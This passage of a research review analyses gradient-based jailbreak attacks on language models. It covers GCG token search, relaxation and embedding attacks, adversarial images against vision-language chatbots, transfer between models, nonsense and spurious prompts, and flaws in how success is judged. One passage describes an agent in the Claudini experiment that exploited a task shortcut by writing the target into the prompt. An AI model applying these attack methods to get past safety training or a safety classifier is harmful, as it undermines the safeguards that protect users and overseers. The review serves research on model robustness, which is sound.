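GCG succeeded, but it needed a lot of computation. In the 2023 experiments it tested 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, so each target required 256,000 runs of a model with 7 billion parameters. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' attack on their best image classifier took 20 gradient steps per picture.

### A straight line over a long jump

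A one-dimensional example shows what goes wrong with the estimate. Let an embedding be a single number e and let the loss be (e − 1)². The current token sits at 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient, 2(e − 1), is −2. Three other tokens are available:

| Candidate's embedding | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −6 | +3 |

The estimate ranks the token at 3 first, although it is the only one that increases the loss. The true change is −2e + e², but the gradient gives only the −2e term. The missing e² is 0.25 for the nearest token and 9 for the farthest. An image attack can take much smaller steps than a token swap can. If it moved the same input by 1/255, the estimated change would be −0.0078, with an error of 0.000015, or about 0.2%.

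Checking the true loss lets GCG avoid the token at 3 if the batch also contains the token at 1. If the batch contains only the token at 3, the loss rises from 1 to 4, because the published algorithm adopts the best candidate in the batch even when it is worse than the current prompt. GCG also doesn't check the true loss of a good token that the estimate left off the shortlist.

Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, measured how inaccurate the gradient's estimate is on real models. For each of 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' test set, they chose four positions in the added text. At each position they tried every token in the vocabulary, 32,000 for three of the models and 128,256 for Llama-3, and ranked the tokens by true loss. They compared this ranking with the gradient's on an overlap score from 0 to 1. The gradient's ranking scored between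 0.503 and 0.517 on the four models, and a random ranking scored about 0.50. Earlier work on image classifiers had found overlaps above 0.90.

The score is too crude to show that the gradient is almost worthless for choosing tokens, even if it suggests that at face value. Two random orderings of 32,000 tokens share under 1% of their top 256, so a random ranking can average 0.50 only if the score gives a lot of weight to the lower parts of the lists, which GCG never uses. The gradient could be useless for ordering the 15,000th token against the 20,000th and still put a few more good tokens than chance into a shortlist.

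The same researchers ran a fairer test of that possibility. They compared GCG with a search that picks its swaps at random but still checks the true loss. After 500 steps on Llama-2, GCG had succeeded on 53.5% of 200 requests and the random search on 28.0%. On Llama-3, GCG reached 44.5% and the random search 33.5%. But a step with a gradient takes 85% longer, and Wang and colleagues estimate that 500 such steps take about as long as 900 random ones. After 1,000 steps, the random search had reached 37.5% on Llama-2 and 47.0% on Llama-3. For roughly equal time, the gradient clearly helped on Llama-2 but not on Llama-3. Rando and colleagues' description of token search as close to random therefore seems a bit harsh for Llama-2 but about right for Llama-3.

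A rough gradient also appears to do as well as an exact one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaced GCG's backward pass with a simple linear formula that estimates the gradient from the model's activations. On requests from HarmBench, another standard test set, the estimated gradient gave 50.9% success on the small open model Qwen2.5-3B, against 49.4% for the exact gradient. On Llama-2 the figures were 19.4% and 17.2%. Both differences are within the margin of error. A single random string per request, with no search, was counted as successful on 5.9% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2. The search therefore contributes something, but this baseline can't separate the gradient's contribution from that of the loss check, because it omits both.

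### Swaps that only work together

Even with perfect estimates of the effect of each single-token swap, a search that makes one swap at a time would miss some solutions. Suppose the target is "mustard" and two neighbouring positions in the prompt hold "cold cat". Changing them to "hot dog" would probably help a lot, but "hot cat" and "cold dog" may not help, so a search that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements would never reach "hot dog". GCG can pass through "cold dog" because it sometimes accepts a worse prompt, but only if nothing else in that batch looks better.

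The 20-token prompt has a million single swaps and about 480 billion double ones, so trying combinations directly is infeasible. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) note that combinations of character edits also grow exponentially with the number of edits, so their attack also makes one change at a time. They cite a proof that attacking text is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, which are mathematically simple. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for prompts by showing that a two-layer network can encode a type of logic puzzle known to be NP-hard. These results concern the worst possible network, so they rule out a fast search that works on every network but don't establish that any particular chatbot is hard to search.

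HotFlip's partial remedy was beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts at once and recomputes the gradient after each edit, so that the second change takes account of the first. In the news experiment, this beat a search that followed a single path, especially when an attack counted as successful only if the model was confident in its wrong answer. GCG went back to a single path, testing many candidates at each step but keeping only one.

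### Random draws and starting points

GCG picks its batch of candidate swaps at random, so two runs from the same starting prompt will usually make different first swaps. The next gradients are then computed from different prompts and produce different shortlists, so the runs diverge further. This variation hardly matters for images, where Mądry and colleagues' restarts all reached similar losses, but nobody has shown the same for tokens.

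Few papers on token search repeat their runs and report the spread. Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) did in *Breadth Beats Depth*, running every setting three times. Each run produced a single string, which they tried on 200 HarmBench requests. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 was 43.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. When they tried the strings on other models, the standard deviation was mostly between 0 and 5 points. In one setting, an improved version of GCG had a mean of 40.8% and a standard deviation of 30.9 points on Qwen2-7B, which would put the best and worst of the three runs at least 53 points apart. That figure may be a misprint, because the average over all seven target models in that setting has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, and such a large swing in one model would have made the average vary more.

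So chance moves the average over 200 requests by a few points in most settings. Two attacks can still be compared if the gap between them is larger than that. A stable average is less helpful to an evaluator who wants to know whether one specific output is reachable, because the average can stay the same while the requests that succeed change from run to run.

### A stand-in for the behaviour

The loss measures exactly what the searcher wants for the marzipan target, but not for a harmful request, because there are countless ways to comply and no formula gives the probability that a reply will be one of them. Like the earlier attacks, GCG therefore targets only the opening of the reply. Its target is a short sentence that agrees to the request and repeats it, and the attack relies on the model to continue complying from there.

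The substitute can fail because a model may produce the target opening without complying with the request. If the target is only the first word, "Sure", the search could succeed by finding a prompt that means "Never mind, tell me a joke", to which a model may agree. Zou and colleagues therefore had the target repeat the request. But a longer target doesn't guarantee compliance either. When Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on such openings, it tended to produce the opening and nothing useful after it, and the program that judged the replies rejected them. A reply can also comply fully without using the chosen opening, but this does not lower the loss.

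Xiao and colleagues identify another problem with searching for one string that works on many requests. The loss for a request doesn't fall to zero once the model complies, so the search keeps optimizing for requests that already succeed and does too little to improve results on the difficult ones. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) proposes replacing the fixed opening with an objective based on what the model's replies mean.

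### Text that splits differently

The search works with token ID numbers, but a chatbot's user sends text, which software splits into tokens again, and the new tokens can differ from the original ones. For example, if the search puts the tokens "mar" and "ble" side by side, they spell "marble", which the software may encode as a single token with its own embedding. The model then receives a prompt that the search never tested, and the loss may be very different from the one the search recorded.

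GCG guards against this by turning each candidate into text and back, and discarding it if the tokens change. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* notes that if every candidate in a batch fails this check, the standard code keeps them all. The filter also narrows the search by removing some low-loss prompts that are valid inputs to the model but that nobody could type.

### Other prompts and other models

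A string that works on one model may do nothing on another. In 2023, strings that Zou and colleagues had computed on Vicuna succeeded on about 34% of requests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on none with Anthropic's Claude 2. They suggest this is partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, so it resembled OpenAI's models more than Anthropic's. Longer searching didn't reliably help. Success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then fell, even as the loss on the models used in the search levelled off. The search seems to have begun exploiting quirks of those models, much as an overtrained network fits quirks of its training data.

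In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open chatbots of about the same size, using the same 100 requests for each. With the computed tokens at the end of the prompt, the success rate ranged from 11% on a DeepSeek model to 94% on a Mistral model. They also computed strings to go at the beginning, which worked better on Qwen2.5 (60% against 45%) but worse on Mistral (71% against 94%). Moving a finished string could make an even larger difference. Strings computed on Llama-2 for the end of the prompt worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests in their original place, and for 73% when a success in either place counted. Some of that 49-point gain comes from having two tries, but it is a large gain for one extra try.

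Results also vary between laboratories that attack the same model. These are success rates for GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2:

| Source | Success | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 84% | one string, tried on 100 new requests |
| Zou and colleagues | 56% | a separate search for each of 100 requests |
| Wang and colleagues | 53.5% | a separate search for each of 200 requests |
| Xiao and colleagues | 43.7% | one string, tried on 200 requests |
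| Eddoubi and colleagues | 40% | a separate search for each of 100 requests |
| Ciosek and colleagues | 17.2% | a separate search for each HarmBench request |

The studies used different requests, different amounts of computation and different judges of what counts as compliance. The spread from 17% to 84% is far larger than the few points between repeated runs within one study. A claim such as "GCG succeeds on 40% of requests with Llama-2" therefore applies only to the experiment that produced it.

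### Better optimisers and the earlier failures

Research in 2025 and 2026 has improved the search considerably. Wang and colleagues' method picks its token swaps at random and smooths the problem by working through a series of weakened versions of the model. After 1,000 steps, it succeeded on 99.5% of requests with Llama-2 and 76.5% with Llama-3, compared with 63.5% and 59.0% for GCG. Xiao and colleagues found that starting many short runs and continuing the most promising ones worked better than one long run. GCG's success on Llama-2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7% in less time, partly because they also changed the rule for choosing the final string. The path with the lowest loss at a given moment often did not lead to the best result.

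In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents designed the search programs. The targets were harmless strings of ten random tokens. The strongest published method reached an average loss of 4.02 (standard deviation 1.0) on targets held back for testing, and automatic tuning of the published methods reduced this to 2.45 (1.2). A program written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26 (0.4). The agents mostly recombined and tuned existing ideas. In a separate experiment on a safety classifier, two independent runs produced very different programs with similar success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 48% for the best published method.

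When a later method solved a request that an earlier one had failed on, the earlier failure came from the search rather than the model's robustness, provided that the model and the judge stayed the same. GCG failed on 36.5% of requests with Llama-2, while Wang and colleagues' method failed on 0.5%, so nearly all of GCG's failures there were failures to find an adversarial prompt that existed. On Llama-3, GCG failed on 41% of requests, and its search accounts for at least 17.5 of those percentage points.

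An early sign of this appeared in the 2023 results. Zou and colleagues' separate searches found a working string for 56% of requests with Llama-2, but a single string computed on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 others. Both rates were measured on requests from the same list, though not on identical sets. So a working string of the same length almost certainly existed for many of the requests on which the separate search failed. Computing the string on many requests at once may have kept the search from overfitting to any one of them.

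The DeepSeek model in Eddoubi and colleagues' study is another example. A search with full access to its gradients succeeded on 11% of requests, compared with 94% for Mistral. Strings computed on Qwen2.5 and Llama-2, without using the DeepSeek model, worked on it for 19% and 20% of the same requests when left in their original position at the end of the prompt. With 100 requests the margin is not large, but it suggests that the 11% considerably understates how vulnerable the model is.

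*Claudini* gives the clearest example of searches missing a solution that exists, because its targets were reachable by design. The prompt could hold 15 tokens and the target only ten, so there was room to write out the target and get the model to repeat it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the agents in the experiment, found this within eight attempts and started its search from a prompt that contained the target. The loss fell to 0.04, lower than any other program achieved. The researchers reasonably excluded the result, since they wanted better search programs and this trick was specific to one task. The result still shows that an easy solution existed, and even the strongest of the 33 published methods had not come close to it. This makes Carlini and colleagues' low pass rates on GPT-2 in 2023 look less surprising.

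Some of the remaining failures may occur because there is no solution to find. Wang and colleagues' method still failed on 23.5% of requests with Llama-3, and nobody knows how many of those have a solution. On Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, Ciosek and colleagues' searches failed on every request they took from JailbreakBench, a third test set. The same searches succeeded on 21% of these requests on Llama-2, so the newer model is clearly harder for GCG. It may also be more robust, but the DeepSeek result is a reason not to assume so before trying a stronger search.

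## Attacks through images and embeddings, where the input is continuous

A language model uses a lookup table to convert tokens into embeddings. Only this table restricts the input to a fixed list, since the embeddings themselves can change by any amount. Some chatbots accept pictures, which bypass the table, and anyone with white-box access can edit the embeddings directly. A search that bypasses the table can use ordinary gradient descent, as on images. Comparing its results with those of token search helps to show why a text attack failed.

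### Pictures that control a chatbot

After their text attacks had mostly failed, Carlini and colleagues attacked four open systems that add an image encoder to a language model: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. In LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, a projector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, which the language model processes along with the text. Every step from pixels to output probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to every pixel.

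The attack was projected gradient descent, as on image classifiers. It started from a picture of random noise and ran for at most 500 steps, with practically no limit on how far the pixels could move. The targets were toxic phrases from the same collection as in the text experiment. The attack succeeded every time:

| System | Success | Mean distortion (ℓ₂ norm) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
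| Mini GPT-4, trained on human preferences | 100% | 2.71 |
| Mini GPT-4, trained on instructions | 100% | 2.51 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

If the picture is 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a norm of 0.86 spread evenly changes each value by about half a brightness level, and a norm of 3.91 by about two and a half. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the distortion in attacks on it is only about three to four and a half times smaller. The small distances mainly show how easy the search was, since the starting picture was noise and had no original content to preserve.

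Mini GPT-4 is the most informative case because its language model is Vicuna with unchanged weights. Vicuna's alignment training had therefore not removed the toxic replies, even though the better text attack elicited them in at most 8% of cases.

But the picture also gave the attacker far more input to control. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 450 bits, while the picture can carry 1.2 million. The difference between 8% and 100% comes from both an easier search and greater control over the input, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

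### Editing the embeddings

An attacker with white-box access can change the embeddings directly, without using an image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that converts the prompt into embeddings as usual, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to some of them, moves all of those a small step at once, and repeats. The attack uses the same loss as GCG and doesn't limit how far the embeddings can move.

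The final vectors in an embedding attack usually match no token, so nobody can type them into a chatbot. The attack matters mainly for open models, which people can run and alter themselves. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, found that embedding attacks got around safety training more efficiently than token attacks or fine-tuning.

### Turning a mixture back into tokens

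Relaxation searches a continuous space but aims to end with text. It replaces the choice of one token at each position with a set of weights over the whole vocabulary. The weights are at least zero and add up to one, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

e = w₁E(1) + w₂E(2) + … + w_V E(V)

Here E(j) is the embedding of token j and V is the size of the vocabulary. Gradient descent can adjust the weights smoothly, but at the end the search has to pick a single token for each position.

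A one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Let the loss again be (e − 1)², and let the vocabulary consist of three tokens:

| Input | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0 | 1 |
| Token B | 3 | 4 |
| Token C | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| ⅔ A and ⅓ B | 1 | 0 |
| ⅓ A and ⅔ C | 1 | 0 |

Both mixtures have a relaxed loss of 0, so the loss does not distinguish them. If the search then keeps only the token with the largest weight, the mixture of A and C becomes C, the best token, but the mixture of A and B becomes A, with a loss of 1. In a search that starts from A, the gradient on B's weight is even twice as large as the gradient on C's, because it is proportional to the token's embedding. This problem barely affects images, because rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 levels changes it by at most half a level.

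GBDA, which had almost always failed on Vicuna, is a relaxation method. It keeps an adjustable score θⱼ for each token and computes the weights as

wⱼ = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((θₖ + gₖ)/T)

where the g's are fresh random numbers at every step and T is a temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the search mostly tests mixtures that are close to real text. When it has finished, it draws tokens at random according to their scores and tries the resulting texts until one works. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* concedes that some of these texts may fail even when the search has brought the relaxed loss down. On text classifiers, this was good enough. GBDA cut the accuracy of a news classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google, from 95.1% to 3.5%.

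Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, point to a weakness in this design. Each random draw is close to a single token, but nothing pushes the underlying probabilities to settle on one. Their method adjusts the weights themselves:

1. Move the weights a step against the gradient.
2. Project them back to the nearest valid set, which makes many of them exactly zero.
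3. If the weights are too spread out, concentrate them. The measure of spread is 1 − Σwⱼ², which is 0 for a single token and 0.44 for a mixture of ⅔ and ⅓.
4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, compute the true loss of that text, and save the text if it is the best so far.

In one run, this narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. With 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, the method succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. Geisler and colleagues report that it matched GCG's results up to ten times faster. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, which processed 25 requests in parallel and divided the time between them, while limited memory forced GCG to use smaller batches than in 2023. The new method sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better text, and Geisler and colleagues judged that effective prompts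 made of actual tokens are much harder to find than relaxed prompts, which use mixtures of tokens.

### Bringing an answer out or writing it in

The main objection to free optimisation of embeddings is that it may supply the answer instead of retrieving it from the model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, faced this problem when they tried to measure how many facts were stored in BERT, a model that fills in blanks such as "Dante was born in ___". For each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, they optimised a few embeddings on a set of known facts and tested them on other facts. Accuracy was 48.6%, up from 42.2% with AutoPrompt, the older token search.

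They then repeated the search on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. AutoPrompt got 0% right, but the optimised embeddings still produced some correct answers, mostly by making the network give the most common answer in the training facts. That strategy can score well, because French was the answer for 60% of the native-language facts and Antarctica for 72% of the continent facts. Even on the trained BERT, the optimised prompt placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

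*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) takes the objection further. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Schwinn and colleagues had used embedding attacks to extract supposedly deleted information from such models, which suggests that the deletion had failed. Chen and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on questions about fictional writers whom other researchers had invented for such tests. It took an average of 3.07 optimised embeddings to get the answers from an ordinary Llama-2 chatbot that had never seen them, 2.95 from a copy trained on them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 from copies trained on them and then trained to forget them.

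The standard deviations were all about 3 or more, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between the models. But the ordinary chatbot's result is still damaging, because the attack drew "deleted" facts from a model that had never learned them.

Chen and colleagues also made models output random strings. One optimised embedding was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A count shows how far this goes beyond what text can do. With 94 possible characters, there are

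94¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10²⁹⁶

strings of 150 characters. If the model always picks its most likely next token, each prompt leads to only one output. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a prompt needs at least 66 tokens before there are as many prompts as strings. So for nearly all of these strings, no shorter text prompt exists, although a single embedding will do.

The count is weaker evidence about harmful replies, because fluent text is far more predictable than random characters and a short prompt can be enough to specify it. GCG found text prompts for many harmful strings, but a successful embedding attack does not by itself show that a matching text prompt exists.

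What an output reveals about the model also depends on how much of it the attack specifies. If the loss covers a complete answer, the search may have supplied all of it, but if the loss covers only a short opening and the model continues for several paragraphs, most of the content has to come from the model. In one of Carlini and colleagues' examples, a chatbot asked for a vile letter to a neighbour wrote a polite complaint, but when it was also given an adversarial picture, it wrote a long string of insults. If the search targeted only the opening words, the choice of insults may reveal something about the model.

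As a control, Zhong and colleagues set aside the facts that simple models could predict from the training facts alone. BERT got 33.0% of the remaining 23,493 right with the optimised embeddings, compared with 26.7% with AutoPrompt and 24.3% with prompts written by people. So at least part of the improvement probably comes from what BERT had learned, though other patterns in the data might explain some of it.

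### Embedding attacks as an upper bound

An evaluator who wants to know how vulnerable a model could be may not mind that the attack is too powerful. Every prompt of n tokens is also a set of n embeddings, so

lowest loss over all embeddings ≤ lowest loss over all token prompts

If no embeddings can produce a behaviour, no text of the same length can either. A failed embedding attack would therefore be valuable evidence of robustness, provided the search came close to the lowest possible loss. But these attacks nearly always succeed when the target is a fixed piece of text, and a successful attack doesn't show whether any text could produce the same behaviour.

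Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a more practical version of the idea, which they compare to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. They tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, all trained to forget hazardous biology, using both text attacks and attacks that alter the model's activations or weights. They required a single change to work across many questions, to keep the attacks from supplying the answers themselves.

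Models that were more vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, but fine-tuning came closer to giving an upper bound on the success of text attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, it did at least as well as a private UK AI Security Institute attack that most of the researchers had not seen. Correlations with the private attack were weaker, and Che and colleagues report clear ones only for removing some of the weights and for fine-tuning on harmless text.

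Embedding attacks are therefore a rough guide to which models are fragile, at least among variants of one model. Fine-tuning has been more reliable than embedding attacks as a cautious estimate of the worst behaviour that text inputs can elicit.

### Pictures that work on other models

Companies that sell access to chatbots usually keep the weights private, so an attacker has to optimize an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the private one. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested this on more than 40 open models, using images optimized to make a model comply with harmful requests of all kinds. The images always worked on the model they were optimized for, usually within 500 steps, whether or not its language model had safety training. Attacking eight models at once took about as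 many steps as attacking one. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

In these experiments, images transferred only between closely related models. An image computed on one model raised the harmfulness score of copies trained on extra data from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% for the original. Further training on the same data gradually weakened the transfer. An image computed on eight near-copies of a target model transferred to the target almost fully in most cases. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they were not ruling out transferable attacks.

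*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that changes to the input can transfer between networks when changes to their internal numbers don't, because networks can store the same information differently. Suppose two networks both output a as their score, but one stores its internal numbers as (a, b) and the other as (b, a). Any change to the input affects both scores equally, but adding 1 to the first internal number raises only the first network's score. If the second network's internal numbers are instead a random rotation of the first's in H dimensions, the effect that carries over averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H of the original effect. For 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.6%.

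Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a chatbot like a change to its activations, because each system's projector places images differently. Their tests on text models fit this account. Optimised embeddings mostly failed on independently developed models but often worked on fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, whose activations pointed in nearly the same directions. The explanation is plausible but not settled, because real networks differ by more than a rotation and the embedding attacks varied a lot between runs.

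Newer attacks transfer better. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that get models other than the one attacked to comply with harmful requests, and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the attacked model. If that is right, part of the apparent robustness in 2024 was due to a weak search for adversarial images, as it had been with text.

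The largest recent results concern a different kind of failure, in which a slightly altered picture makes a chatbot describe another scene of the attacker's choice. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, computed such pictures using only open image encoders. The pictures succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier methods. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reached up to 93% on a similar set of commercial models without querying them while computing the pictures.

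These results don't contradict the 2024 findings, because a wrong description requires much less of the language model. If the encoder represents a photograph as a market scene, a language model that describes a market is working normally. The attack has fooled the encoder much as an adversarial example fools an image classifier, and such examples have long transferred between networks. The attack therefore provides little evidence about what the language model has learned or which requests it would comply with. This may also be why longer reasoning didn't reliably protect the models Nie and colleagues tested, and sometimes made the error worse.

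## Nonsense and irrelevant prompts, and what counts as adversarial in text

When an altered photograph makes a chatbot describe the wrong scene, anyone who looks at the photograph can see the mistake. But token searches mostly return strings that nobody would write, and it is often unclear how a model should reply to them. So an evaluator has to work out what a successful search has found before treating it as evidence about the model.

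### Nonsense that produces chosen sentences

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, ran GCG on targets that were mostly harmless. (James Zou is not the Zou who led the work on GCG.) They collected 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines, 200 opening sentences from company emails and 200 toxic strings from AdvBench. For each target they looked for a 20-token prompt on four chatbots, and counted a success if the reply contained the exact target. They call the resulting prompts LM Babel. These are the success rates:

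| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails | Toxic strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

For targets of up to 10 tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on the smaller Vicuna and 71% on the smaller Llama-2. Above 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%. This drop is too large to be explained only by longer targets having more tokens to get right. If every token had the same chance of coming out right, 91% at 10 tokens would mean about 81% at 22 tokens. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model relies more on what it has already written. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on Wikipedia sentences from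 40% to 67% on the smaller Llama-2.

Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, also seemed to matter. The kinds of text with higher average perplexity were harder to produce, although the researchers found no clear trend among individual targets. The success rate for strings of random tokens was below 3%. GCG's limitations probably explain some of these failures, at least for short strings, because a prompt could ask the model to repeat them, as in the *Claudini* experiment.

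The prompts are less random than they look. On average, two of the 20 tokens also occurred in the target. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which appeared in none of the targets, and some prompts for headlines contained "news" or "title". For a target sentence stating that *Porrorchis* is a genus of worms, Vicuna wrote the sentence and then added a common name for the worms, apparently made up from a fragment in the prompt. Another target described *Moskva* as an album by the pop group Glukoza. The prompt contained "Mosk", "Russian" and "Studio", and Vicuna replied with a very similar sentence about a different Russian band's *Moskva*. That counts as a failure, but a person guessing the topic from the same fragments might have done no better.

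These prompts are also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts on the smaller models, and changing two broke more than 90%. Deleting the punctuation from prompts for Llama-2 broke 97%. Cherepanova and Zou propose this as a simple defence, though an attacker who knew about it could search for prompts without punctuation. An evaluator who tries random strings will almost never find a working prompt, and small variations on known ones will usually fail.

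### Toxic targets were no harder to reach

All four models produced the toxic strings more often than any other kind of target, although their developers had trained them to avoid such text. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that this training may not extend to prompts very unlike ordinary language.

That may well be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harmfulness. The toxic strings also had some of the lowest perplexity, and the search tends to succeed more often on low-perplexity targets. A better test would compare the same targets on a model before and after training against them. The researchers did something close to this with a version of Llama-2 that others had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The search produced 66% of 60 sentences about the books on the original model and 36% on the retrained one. So training against particular content can make it harder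 to elicit, but not impossible.

The experiment can't show whether the retrained model still knew the books, because a search that specifies a complete sentence may supply the content itself, as with embedding attacks. Some of the 60 sentences were false. One gave Hermione a white cat named Snowy, but her cat in the books is ginger and called Crookshanks.

Nonsense prompts were hardly needed to make Vicuna produce the target text. Cherepanova and Zou also tried a plain request to repeat each target. For the smaller Vicuna, their average losses correspond to a typical probability of 78% for each token of the toxic strings after the plain request and 84% after the nonsense prompt. For the smaller Llama-2, the figures were 8% and 62%, so the nonsense prompts helped much more. Some of Llama-2's gap may come from the measure, which counts any polite opening before the repeated sentence against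 the chatbot. But Llama-2's figure for plain requests was higher for Wikipedia sentences, at 15%, which suggests that it was also less likely to repeat a sentence if it was toxic.

### Irrelevant prompts that change answers

A prompt can be perfectly readable and still have no obvious connection with its effect. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's question, that would change a model's answers without mentioning the task:

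1. A language model writes 24 prompts about something unrelated, such as a persona or a ritual, that still ask for a direct answer to the question.
2. A filter rejects any prompt with task-related words, such as "equation" for mathematics.
3. The target model answers a set of questions with each prompt, and the program keeps the five prompts with the best scores.
4. The first model writes 24 variations on those five, and the filtering and scoring start again, for three rounds in all.
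5. A separate set of questions decides which prompt wins.

The search needs only the target model's answers, and it tries about a hundred prompts where GCG tries hundreds of thousands.

Batorski and colleagues tested four models on seven sets of questions, including school mathematics, medical exams and murder mysteries. The largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, averaged 73.2% correct with the irrelevant prompts, 68.0% with prompts from PromptWizard, a program that writes prompts for a specific task, and 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. On the three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts did almost as well as the best alternative.

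The irrelevant content probably did not improve accuracy. The main comparison doesn't include a model with no added prompt, so it can't show how much any of the prompts helped. With a prompt that the search had found for medical questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 scored 14% on school mathematics, compared with 90% with a prompt found for mathematics. With medical prompts, the smallest Qwen model got 0.1% of the mathematics answers right. The prompts probably caused these low scores by asking for answers in a multiple-choice format, which the marking program could not match to a number. Distraction alone is unlikely to have had such a large effect. Batorski and colleagues also tried gibberish prompts that kept only enough English to specify the form of the answer. On a set of hard science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with these prompts and 54.4% with the readable ones.

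The researchers then changed the goal from correct answers to odd behaviours, and compared the irrelevant prompts with plain commands such as "Always pick the first answer". These are the rates at which Qwen3.5-27B did what the search wanted:

| Behaviour | Questions | Plain command | Irrelevant prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose option A | elementary science | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| Choose a wrong answer | elementary science | 92.0% | 81.0% |
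| Give an even number | school mathematics | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| Give a prime number | school mathematics | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| Give a number below 10 | school mathematics | 78.0% | 18.3% |

The first two effects are large. With ordinary prompts, the model answered about 95% of the science questions correctly. The prime number result is much less convincing. All four models gave a prime 14% to 15% of the time, or slightly more, which is what we would expect if the prompts had no effect and about one in seven correct answers happened to be prime. The comparison doesn't include the rate for ordinary prompts, which would settle this.

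The prompts that worked best hinted at the behaviour they were meant to cause, so "irrelevant" is also too strong a word for them. The researchers had the writing model use themes of being first to make the target model choose option A, and themes of misdirection to make it answer wrongly. Gibberish, which carries no such hint, got Qwen3.5-27B to choose option A on 57% of the hard science questions, compared with 99.7% for readable prompts. The researchers checked that their prompts were no closer in meaning to descriptions of the tasks than random text was, but a prompt unrelated to a science question can still suggest picking whatever comes first.

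### Harm has no formula and prompts have no limit

Rando and colleagues argue that disputes like these affect most research on attacking language models. They presented their review, "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes, but an attack on a chatbot is usually counted as successful if the reply is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Researchers mostly use another language model to judge replies, and these judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it's harmless. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it can score almost perfectly and still miss the attacks that the judge misses. Non-expert human judges are also unreliable, because they often can't tell whether dangerous instructions would work. The search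 for attacks optimises only a proxy for harm, such as whether the reply begins by agreeing to the request.

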